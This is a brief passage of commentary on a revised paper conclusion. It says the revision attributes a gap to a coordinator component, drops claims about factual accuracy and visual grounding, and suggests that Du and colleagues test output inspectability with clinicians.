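Unlike the original conclusion, this version attributes the gap to the coordinator and makes no separate claims about factual accuracy or visual grounding. It also replaces "accountability" with a plain description of what a reader can inspect. Being able to inspect the system's output in this way is still useful, particularly compared with getting only an answer, and Du and colleagues could test this feature with the experienced clinicians they hope to recruit.
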